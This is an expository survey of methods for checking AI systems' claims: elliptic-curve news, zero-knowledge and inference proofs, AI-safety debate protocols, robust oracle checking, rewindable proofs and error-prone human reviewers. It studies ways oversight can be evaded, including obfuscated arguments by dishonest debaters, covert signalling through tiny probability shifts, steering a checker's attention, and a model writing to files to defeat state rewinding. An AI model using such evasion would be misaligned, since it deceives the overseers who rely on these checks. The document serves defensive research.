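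In autumn 2026, several groups used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design discrete logarithm algorithms that in theory run in less than exponential time. Posts on social media then announced the end of elliptic-curve signatures. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), Satoru Kanno (菅野) applied one of the new algorithms to P-256, a widely used curve, and found that one step would take much more work than the entire standard attack. Kanno sees no reason in this paper to lower the curve's estimated 128 bits of security, but doesn't rule out faster versions of the algorithm.

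A different discovery, still secret, is more worrying. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The notice, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, mentions discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the details of the advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the agency had already recommended the same alternatives.

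Later reports support Valsorda's reading, at least for some curves. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat a curve called BN254 as insecure. Tornado Cash, a service for private payments, relies on SNARKs that use this curve, and the foundation advised Tornado Cash's users to withdraw their money. The foundation said that today's computers could carry out the attack, but that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

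*Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers BLS12-381, the curve that secures Ethereum's signatures, comfortably safe, though he based this partly on unverified rumours. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had known of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October and that OpenAI reproduced the finding in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) reports that the weakness affects only one version of the technology.

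Receivers should stop accepting new proofs that depend on BN254. Old proofs are harder to judge. One from 2023 is still good evidence if its date is certain and nobody could carry out the attack at the time. A certificate that 131 is prime never needs to be reassessed in this way.

The public has to take most of this on trust because the laboratories are withholding their methods. If the attack on a particular curve is practical, the laboratories could demonstrate it without revealing how it works. Anyone can use a hash function to turn tomorrow's newspaper headline into a point P on the curve. If a laboratory then published the number k for which kG = P, anyone could check it by multiplying G by k, and nobody could plausibly have known k in advance.

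Buterin says Ethereum has reworked its plans to rely more on hash-based systems, often called STARKs, which use no elliptic curves. Halvorsen reports that Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. One of those standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so their statement is reassuring about the hash functions, but a STARK can fail in other ways.

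Many STARKs check fewer positions than their designers can prove to be sufficient. The designers rely instead on conjectures about how easily sampling detects a false encoding. Kadianakis warns that researchers had disproved some of these conjectures by late 2025, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. A forger would then need about a million times less work. The foundation now wants systems that have 128 bits of security without relying on any such conjecture. They will still need a secure hash function, but their designers can do without the conjectures by sampling more positions, which makes the proofs longer.

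AI systems are also finding weaknesses in newer cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Guan and colleagues doubt that people should rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions to supervise AI systems when AI increasingly threatens those assumptions. This worry applies especially if the proof's sender is an AI system that may be better at cryptanalysis than anyone on the receiver's side.

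### Proofs that keep the evidence secret

A proof is zero-knowledge if the receiver learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the paper that defined interactive proofs. Their test is whether the receiver, working alone and without the sender's secret, could have produced a realistic transcript of the exchange. If so, the receiver can't learn anything about the secret from a real transcript. The ability to fake transcripts doesn't undermine soundness, because it relies on choosing the challenges first, which a sender in a live exchange can't do.

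The sum-check protocol isn't zero-knowledge as it stands, because the message 5X + 3 reveals the partial sums 3 and 8. Senders can hide such values by adding random polynomials. With a zero-knowledge proof, a Tornado Cash user can prove that one of the deposits is theirs without revealing which one, and a taxpayer could prove that a tax bill follows from signed documents without disclosing their income.

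### Proofs of AI inference

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input. A customer who pays for an expensive model usually can't tell whether the company has quietly substituted a cheaper one. The company could publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and attach a SNARK to each answer. The formal statement would be roughly this:

*There are weights that match the published commitment and with which this program, given this input and this random seed, produces this output.*

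The proof can be zero-knowledge, so the company doesn't have to reveal the weights. Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits the sum-check protocol because every entry in the product is a sum. Rounding is harder to handle because models normally use approximate decimal arithmetic, while proof systems work with exact whole numbers modulo a prime. The company may therefore prove a statement about a slightly different version of the model.

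The exact wording of the statement matters here as much as it did for the 123 software libraries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the company can pick the random seed, it can run the model a thousand times and send the answer it likes best, with a valid proof. The input must also include any instructions the company adds to the customer's question. If the statement lets the company keep them secret, the proof shows only that some set of instructions leads the model to give this answer, and those instructions might have told it to recommend the company's own products.

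Even a perfect proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is true. If the model wrongly answers that the prime number 8,053 is composite, the company can still prove that the model gave this answer. Like a signature, the proof certifies where the answer came from. This is useful if independent testers have measured how reliable the model with this commitment is, because the customer can be sure that the answer came from that model.

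Gabbay proposes a cryptographic version of Necula's proof-carrying code, in which a SNARK certifies what an AI system does, whichever model it uses. Before an AI travel assistant books a flight, for example, it would have to prove that the booking meets a formal policy, perhaps a maximum price and a list of permitted airlines. The airline or bank could check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the traveller's private data. As with Necula's proofs, the proof shows only that the policy has been met. If the traveller asks for the most pleasant route, somebody has to judge what is pleasant, because no one has a formal definition of it that a SNARK could check.

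## Checking answers that rest on human judgment

A traveller can say whether a route seems pleasant without being able to define the word, and many more important claims also rest on human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Only a lawyer, or in the worst case a court, can say what a clause means, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. But having lawyers read every draft in full would be far too expensive, especially if each reading produced only one piece of feedback for training the model.

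Computer scientists treat the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers with no known description of how it works inside. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. The claim "this contract is sound" then means that a certain procedure outputs "yes" after asking the oracle about each clause and combining the answers. An AI sender may be able to predict what lawyers would say. The receiver has to pay real lawyers, so the goal is to check the claim with as few questions as possible.

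### Why the earlier methods don't carry over

A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold whatever oracle the computation consults. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the view of researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof must relativize to be useful for AI safety.

The sum-check protocol behind IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize. It ends with the receiver calculating a polynomial at a random point, such as x = 10, y = 7. The receiver can do this because the two parties have translated "x and y" into the polynomial xy, which has a value at that point even though truth values are only 0 or 1. A lawyer's judgment has no such translation. The lawyer can say whether clause 12 conflicts with clause 30, but has no answer for an input that isn't a question about the contract, so the receiver can't carry out the last step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues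 point out that IP = PSPACE is false for some oracles, so a cleverer proof of the same theorem wouldn't help.

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no efficient method lets a receiver check a single sender's claims about every computation that uses an oracle. To see why, suppose a procedure asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions, the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and the output is whether the number of yeses is odd. A cheating sender picks one question at random, pretends that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves honestly. Its messages are the ones an honest sender would send if the oracle had given that answer, and the receiver would have to accept them in that case. The receiver can therefore detect the lie only by asking the real oracle the altered question. If it asks a thousand questions, it has at most a one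 in a thousand chance of including that one.

### Two senders who disagree

Debate avoids this obstacle by adding a second sender and assuming that one of the two argues for the truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. The judge can't follow everything the systems have computed, but they can narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

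Suppose sender A claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes", and sender B claims that it ends in "no". A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If A's final answer is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and B chooses which half to examine. A then states the memory contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks the oracle.

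If A is honest, every step is correct, so A passes the check whatever B chooses. If A is lying, an honest B can compare each of A's statements with the true memory contents and trace the mistake to a single step. The procedure relativizes because no one needs a formula for the oracle.

Irving and colleagues proved that when both senders have unlimited computing power, a polynomial-time judge can use debate to settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. A judge who examines a single sender's answer directly can settle only questions in NP.

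"AI safety via debate" also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, a classifier trained to recognize digits from a few pixels. The judge was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels. This comparison slightly favors debate, because the judge of a debate had to choose between only two digits instead of all ten.

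### Debate between senders with limited computing power

The result DEBATE = PSPACE leaves open whether an honest sender would have enough computing power to win. If exposing a lie requires searching through every possible solution, a real AI system will lose to the liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest sender needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem.

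In the simplest version, A writes out a full transcript of the computation, including its prediction of each of the oracle's answers. B points to one step it considers wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it uses, then checks it with at most one question to the oracle, however long the contract is. If the computation takes T steps, the honest side needs roughly T log T steps, however much computing power the other side has.

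Real people disagree, so a second version treats the oracle's answers as random. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine helps students learn, and tells it to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, A states the probability that a randomly chosen person would call it flawed. If A says 75% for a study and B objects, the judge polls people about it, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

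This version works only if the final output isn't too sensitive to the probabilities. Suppose that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. The number of answers the judge needs is then proportional to K² and doesn't depend on T. But the constant is so large that, with the numbers in the published protocol, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers even when K is 1. The designers probably didn't try to make this number small, but nobody could run the protocol in this form with human judges.

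Both versions need a transcript made up of steps that people can judge, and need people to judge them correctly. Chen and colleagues are more doubtful about the senders. Debate assumes that the two AI systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. If both have picked up the same false belief in training, neither will object to it and the judge will never see it. This matters most after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend to use no human judges at that stage and to let A's answer stand unless B finds a flaw.

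Their theorems show that an honest strategy exists and wins, but they don't show that training will find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four conditions a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. The agent must have become good at debating, and being good at debating must imply being mostly honest. The agent must also stay about as honest once it is in use, and a few errors in its job must do no great harm. The theorems bear mainly on the second condition.

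### Obfuscated arguments

A transcript that people can judge may be far too long to write. An AI system might use patterns it learned in training to solve a problem in a thousand steps, each of which takes another thousand steps to justify to a person. A full transcript would then have a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about doubly-efficient debate, describes a tempting shortcut. Debater A writes out the thousand short steps, debater B picks one, and A expands only that one, so A writes 2,000 steps in all.

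The shortcut fails if B knows that A has made a mistake but can't tell where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored when they wrote. Suppose A claims that the number is prime. A splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. B can run a primality test and be practically certain that A is wrong, but B can't say which range contains a factor without making progress on factoring the number. If B guesses, A splits the chosen range again. B would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor.

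The 2024 protocol avoids this trap because A would have to write out every trial division beforehand, which is impossible. The trap returns if A only has to expand the part B chooses.

B can still tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest B can say the same about a long, correct argument. The judge would have to check a great many individual steps to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

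Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that depend on it. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, where dishonest debaters could often build such arguments with no obvious sign that anything was wrong. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then chooses another. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in 1,024 attempts. The debater can therefore expect several of the subclaims to be false without knowing which ones.

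They conclude that if the senders have limited computing power, debate falls well short of PSPACE. The judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may toss coins. So the honest sender must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that a checker can go through.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting B test whether A can solve the kind of subproblem its argument relies on. For factoring, B could multiply two secret primes and ask A which range contains the smaller one. If A can't answer, B has no reason to trust its claims about the ranges for RSA-2048. This works only when B can make up similar problems whose solutions it already knows, and the post also reports cases where the idea fails.

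### Putting probabilities on the steps

Another reply appeared in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires the second sender to find the mistake. The first sender, the prover, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low. The two senders repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

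Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains the smaller factor. The estimator answers that exactly one range contains it and that each is equally likely to be the one. It thus gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance at all, which is consistent. Now the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the range is empty, the prover gains 0.1, the difference between 100% and 90%. If the range contains the factor, the prover loses 0.9. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is gains on average

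0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same thing happens when it splits the range again. A prover can't profit from a flaw that it is unable to locate itself.

In general, the estimator needs only estimates that this particular prover can't improve on, not the true probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can find such estimates with a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. The multiple contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten ranges above, so practical debates would have to split claims into very few parts.

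An honest prover can lose in this protocol to a dishonest estimator that expresses a little doubt about every subclaim. If the argument needs all the subclaims, these small doubts add up. The prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that are all necessary, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could defeat the whole proof.

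A judge who uses this protocol will therefore reject some correct arguments, but does not need stability to reject false ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one. The stability requirement excludes most of mathematics, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that an argument built from fuzzy human judgments deserves suspicion if it depends on every one of them. They corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after the team's three newest members found an error in the main theorem.

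Even with a stable argument, the honest prover may win by very little. With d levels, the theorem guarantees the prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where the final round is worth up to 1. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, that minimum is about one four-millionth, a reward that a training process would have trouble detecting.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the judge always reaches the right verdict, the winning sender still chooses which true things to mention, in what order, and how to word them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a sender can use this freedom to pursue some other aim while winning honestly.

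They work out one case in detail, using the 2024 protocol with random answers. A reports a probability at every step, and the judge has to tolerate small errors. Suppose A wants to reveal a hidden fact that has nothing to do with the question, such as which of two companies paid for the research. Instead of 75%, it can report 75.1% for one company and 74.9% for the other. Small shifts like these don't affect who wins. The information the transcript carries about the hidden fact grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds, so a shift one tenth as large needs about a hundred times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

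As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent also look for discrepancies that persist over many rounds. This makes more work for the judge and leaves A less room.

No human judge would notice a difference between 75% and 75.1%, so the result is mainly a warning about signals to other programs that read the transcript. The broader worry, that a sender could steer a person by choosing which true arguments to present, is more important and harder to state as a theorem.

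### One sender and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues return to a single sender because they would rather not rely on either of two AI systems being truthful. No single-sender method can work for every oracle computation, so they limit themselves to robust ones, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

The sender first lists every question the computation asked the oracle, with the answers. With this list in place of the oracle, the rest is ordinary computation, and the sender can use methods related to sum-check to prove that the computation leads to the claimed output. The receiver then picks some entries at random and asks the real oracle those questions.

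Suppose a false output can have a passing proof only if more than 5% of the answers on the sender's list are wrong. If the receiver asks about 90 answers chosen at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is less than 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. The receiver needs 90 questions whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten billion.

Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so if the sender lies about whether a study is flawed, the computation may go on to ask questions it wouldn't otherwise have asked. Chen and colleagues count only the lies as wrong answers, not correct answers to questions that came up because of an earlier lie.

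The sampling works only if the sender can't change the list afterwards. Otherwise the sender could use false answers in its proof and give true ones whenever the receiver asked. In one version of the protocol, the sender commits to the list with a tree of hashes, as in a SNARK. The receiver's work then hardly depends on the length of the list, but soundness relies on cryptography.

A second version needs no cryptographic assumption. The sender gives the receiver a checksum, a string computed from the list so that two lists with only a few differences never have the same one. The other checks restrict the sender to lists that differ from each other in only a few places, and only one of these matches the checksum. The sender therefore can't use one list in one part of the proof and a slightly different list in another. However, the receiver's work grows with the length of the list, although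 it stays well below the work of running the computation.

### What robustness excludes

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that changes with a handful of answers doesn't mean much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point with a survey. A few wrong answers hardly affect the average, but a single one changes whether the number of yeses is odd, which isn't useful to know.

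People want to know whether a contract is sound, but one bad clause can ruin a contract with 1,000 clauses. A sender can therefore turn the right verdict into the wrong one by lying about one answer in a thousand. Drafters have achieved large effects with a few phrases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained enormous power in New York by drafting laws that legislators passed without noticing their effect.

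Chen and colleagues, who also use the contract example, suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes but does little against a sender who knows where the bad clause is. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, and all of them would object to the bad one. To flip the majority on that clause, the sender needs to falsify 51 of the 101,000 answers, or about 0.05%. The receiver would need to sample about 9,100 answers to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of these, and for the same money it could have every clause read nine times.

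Debate works much better in this case, provided the opponent can find the bad clause and points it out. Sampling works well for conclusions that depend on the overall pattern of the evidence, such as whether most studies support a drug.

Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, in which the receiver needs to ask only one question. It requires an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. They suggest that a database could be put in this form, but someone trustworthy would have to calculate the polynomial, and its value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database. The protocol doesn't apply to lawyers' opinions, because they don't follow such a polynomial.

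The method in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) needs neither robustness nor an honest opponent, because the oracle signs each of its answers. The sender collects a signed opinion on every clause and proves that the signatures are valid and that the opinions lead to the claimed verdict. The sender can't fake an opinion without forging a signature. This saves the receiver time, but the receiver has to trust the signers, and lawyers still have to judge every clause. Chiesa and colleagues also prove that without such signatures, some oracle computations have no zero-knowledge check, even in a debate and even if the receiver works for as long as the computation itself takes.

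### Restoring a saved state

Cryptographers usually assume that the sender runs on someone else's computer. When the sender is an AI model running on the receiver's own machine, the receiver can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask a different question, with the model having no memory of the first. Guan and colleagues used this ability in October 2026 to build what they call rewindable interactive proofs.

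Restoring the saved state takes the place of a commitment. Suppose the model has worked out a long encoded proof and the receiver wants to read entries 3 and 700. The receiver asks for entry 3, restores the model to its state just after it finished the proof, and asks for entry 700. The model can't make its second answer fit the first, because the restored state contains no record of the request for entry 3. Each possible question has one fixed answer, just as if the model had handed over the whole proof in writing.

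The receiver can therefore check a robust computation without hash functions, and soundness holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. The method can also be faster than a SNARK because it needs fewer bits of security. Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough, instead of the usual 128, because the model gets only one attempt, which the receiver sees, while someone forging a SNARK can make unlimited attempts in private. When they converted Flock, a fast proof system for hash calculations, to the new method, producing a proof took roughly half as long.

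They tested the full protocol on handwritten digits, using a judge like the one from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Given six random pixels of an image and a candidate digit, the oracle returns "yes" if it would classify the image as that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many sets of six pixels and outputs whether most of the answers are "yes". The largest version makes 2²⁶ queries, about 67 million.

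The receiver needed a median of about 76 questions, and this number hardly changed between the smallest version, with 256 questions, and the largest. The formula is the same as for the 90 samples. In a typical image about 31% of the answers would have to change before the output could, and 0.69⁷⁷ is just under 2⁻⁴¹, half of the error that the designers allowed. (The other half covers the rest of the proof.)

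The receiver did less well on computing time. Checking was slower than running the whole computation until there were about seven million questions, and at 67 million it took an eighth as long as the computation. The sender took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. The test took each answer from a table the researchers had prepared, so these ratios would be better with a slow or expensive oracle.

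Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't need their protocol. To find the majority answer among 67 million, a receiver can ask about 76 of the questions at random, without a sender. They also picked images whose results were already fairly robust. The protocol would be worth using for a computation that chooses later questions based on earlier answers, or that does something more complicated with the answers than count them. Nobody has yet tried it on such a computation with real human judgments.

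The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the state that the receiver restores. For example, a model that can write to a file could record in it that the receiver asked for entry 3. After the receiver restores the saved state, the model could read the file and make up an entry 700 to match. A search tool or a message to another program could serve the same purpose, and many AI agents have access to all three. The receiver would have to block them during the check or restore them along with the model.

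The receiver also has to control the machine. A company can do this with its own model, the case Guan and colleagues have in mind, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet can't. The customer could ask the company to restore a saved state between questions, but would then have to trust the company to do it.

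## Checking as a person who makes mistakes and gets tired

The protocols for legal contracts count a lawyer's answer as correct by definition and leave the rest of the checking to a program. But people who ask an AI system for a timetable or a derivation usually check it themselves, and they may misread a line or stop paying attention. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates what such a person can still conclude. An earlier version of the model, in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025), assumed an idealized reviewer.

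Their running example is a conference schedule. An AI system draws up the timetable and claims that it is free of conflicts. For this to be true, the records must show that all speakers and rooms are free at the times of their sessions, and sessions that overlap must never have a speaker or a room in common. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists all of these requirements. In each round, the organizer draws one at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose the organizer draws the requirement that a speaker named Lee can attend both of her sessions. If her keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, the check fails, regardless of any explanation the AI system gives.

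The organizer sets a maximum number of rounds and rejects the schedule if any check fails or if too few checks have passed after the last round.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random misses the broken one 19 times in 20. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when carried out correctly, whatever the sender does. Here q is 0.95.

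The person's reliability, c, is the lowest chance that they carry out a check correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the organizer draws a broken requirement and also checks it correctly, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

b = 1 − c(1 − q).

If c is 0.95, b is 1 − 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.9525.

The organizer keeps a running score, called the evidence, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by b, which here raises it by about 5%, and a failed check sets it to 0. The organizer chooses δ, the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, and accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

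To see why this rule is sound, suppose the claim is false and the evidence is now M. The next check passes with some probability p, which is at most b. The evidence becomes M/b if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so its average next value is pM/b, which is at most M. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average, given everything that has happened so far, is called a nonnegative supermartingale. An example is the money of a gambler who never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games.

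According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the mathematician Jean Ville studied such betting processes in 1939. Ville's inequality limits how often they can grow large. Let P be the chance that the evidence reaches 1/δ at some point within the allowed rounds. Imagine that the organizer stops as soon as this happens, or else after the last round. The average evidence at that moment is at most 1, its starting value, because no rule for when to stop can make an unfavourable game profitable on average. But the evidence is at least 1/δ whenever it has reached the threshold, and it is never negative, so

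P × 1/δ ≤ average final evidence ≤ 1.

Therefore P is at most δ.

The rounds don't have to be independent, and the sender can adapt its answers to everything the organizer has asked. The organizer can also stop as soon as the evidence is high enough. Ville's inequality allows this, whereas the better-known Markov's inequality would cover only a moment that the organizer had picked in advance. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as a generalization of Markov's.

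The guarantee applies to one fixed schedule. If the AI system keeps sending new schedules with conflicts, and each has a 5% chance of passing the check, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. An evidence value of 20 also doesn't mean that a schedule is 95% likely to be free of conflicts, since that also depends on how often the AI system produces conflict-free ones.

### Twenty requirements

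With c = 0.95, the evidence reaches 20 after 62 passes in a row. A good schedule is accepted only if the AI system answers adequately in all 62 rounds and the organizer checks every answer correctly. If every answer is adequate, the chance of acceptance is at least 0.95⁶², or about 4%. With c = 0.999, the organizer needs 59 passes, and the chance is at least about 94%.

The 4% is a worst case, in which every mistake on a good schedule is a false alarm. Real organizers would probably do better, because someone who misreads a time will often still conclude, correctly, that two sessions don't clash. But the guarantee allows for a 4% chance of accepting a good schedule and nearly a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. If the true figures were that poor, the organizer would learn nothing useful from an acceptance.

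Checking all 20 requirements once is better:

| Procedure | c | Checks | Bad schedule accepted, at most | Good schedule accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.95 | 62 | 5% | 4% |
| Random draws | 0.999 | 59 | 5% | 94% |
| Every requirement once | 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 36% |
| Every requirement once | 0.999 | 20 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Every requirement once, with a second look at failures | 0.95 | 20 or more | 10% | 95% |

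In the last row, the organizer rejects the schedule only if a requirement fails twice. This removes most false alarms if the second check is as reliable as the first. It also makes the organizer more likely to miss a real conflict, since they could overlook it in either check.

When a schedule may break only one requirement, random sampling always takes more checks than going through the list. For δ = 0.05 it takes about three times as many, because the organizer keeps drawing requirements that have already passed. Sampling is worthwhile when a false claim must break a large share of the requirements. If every false claim broke at least a fifth of them, an organizer with c = 0.95 would need 15 passing checks, whether the list had a hundred entries or a million. Robust computations and encoded proofs guarantee that a false claim breaks a large share, but a schedule doesn't.

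### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a random check that works well even when a claim contains only one error. Suppose a sender claims that C is the product of two square tables of numbers, A and B. The receiver makes a list t of random 0s and 1s, multiplies B by t, and multiplies A by the result. The answer should equal C times t.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the sender's matrix C has 51 in place of 50. If t is (1, 1), B times t is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). C times t is (41, 94), so the check fails. If t is (1, 0), both sides give (19, 43), and the check passes.

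The wrong entry is in the second column, so the two sides differ whenever the second number in t is 1, which is half the time. If C has several wrong entries, their effects can cancel, but for at most half of the possible lists. This is because changing the number in t for a wrong entry's column from 0 to 1, with the other numbers held fixed, changes the difference between the two sides, so the difference can't be zero for both values.

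The false-pass bound is therefore one half. With c = 0.95, b is 0.525 and each pass nearly doubles the evidence. The receiver needs only 5 passes and has at least about a 77% chance of accepting a correct product. The test also saves work on large tables. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes at most three million.

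Zhang and colleagues use Freivalds' test to show that several small checks can be better than one big one. They compare a person who multiplies two 20 × 20 tables directly with one who runs five rounds of the test, using the same calculating tool and the same total effort. In their example, direct multiplication goes wrong 6.2% of the time, which is too often to meet a 5% limit on false acceptance. Five rounds of the test keep false acceptance to at most 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct products.

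However, they had to assume how mentally demanding each task is. When they halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it met both targets too. The example therefore shows that splitting a check can help, but not how often it does.

### Asking about whatever looks suspicious

An organizer who sees Lee's name in three sessions on one morning will want to ask about those sessions. But if the organizer asks only questions like these, the bound from random draws no longer applies, and a cheating sender can try to direct the organizer's attention to parts of the schedule that are fine.

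Zhang and colleagues solve this by mixing the two kinds of question. Before each round, the organizer fixes a probability λ of asking about a requirement drawn at random from the full list, and otherwise asks about whatever looks suspicious. The sender can influence what looks suspicious but not the random draw. In the worst case the follow-up questions never find anything, so for 20 requirements the false-pass bound becomes 1 − λ/20.

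If λ is one half and c is 0.95, the organizer needs 125 passes instead of 62. Every pass adds the same small amount of evidence, whichever kind of question produced it. The follow-up questions may well expose a conflict much sooner, but they don't strengthen the guarantee unless someone can prove how often they would expose one.

The number of passes needed grows quickly with the length of the list. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements, one on availability for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. With c = 0.9, the organizer would need 332 passes if every question were random, and 1,663 if only one in five were.

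### How reliable are people?

The structure of the task determines q, but someone has to measure c, and nobody has done so for this kind of review. Measuring it is hard because the guarantee needs a value that holds in every round, including late rounds and rounds where the sender has deliberately made its answer confusing. An average over many people and tasks isn't enough.

Tiredness limits how long a review can usefully last. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the chance c that the reviewer does a check correctly starts at 98.5% and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each round. A check done correctly passes a false claim at most 20% of the time. The reviewer needs at least two checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10%, but with more than 11, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls below 80%.

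Experiments on related tasks suggest that c is often far below 0.95. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to judge step-by-step solutions to school-level word problems. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and those who saw the steps as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

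In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did worse, catching 44% of the planted errors and raising false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. Comparing two scheduled times is much easier than rating a teacher, but an organizer with these error rates would need 135 passes to reach the threshold for 20 requirements, and fewer than one good schedule in a million would get through them all without a false alarm.

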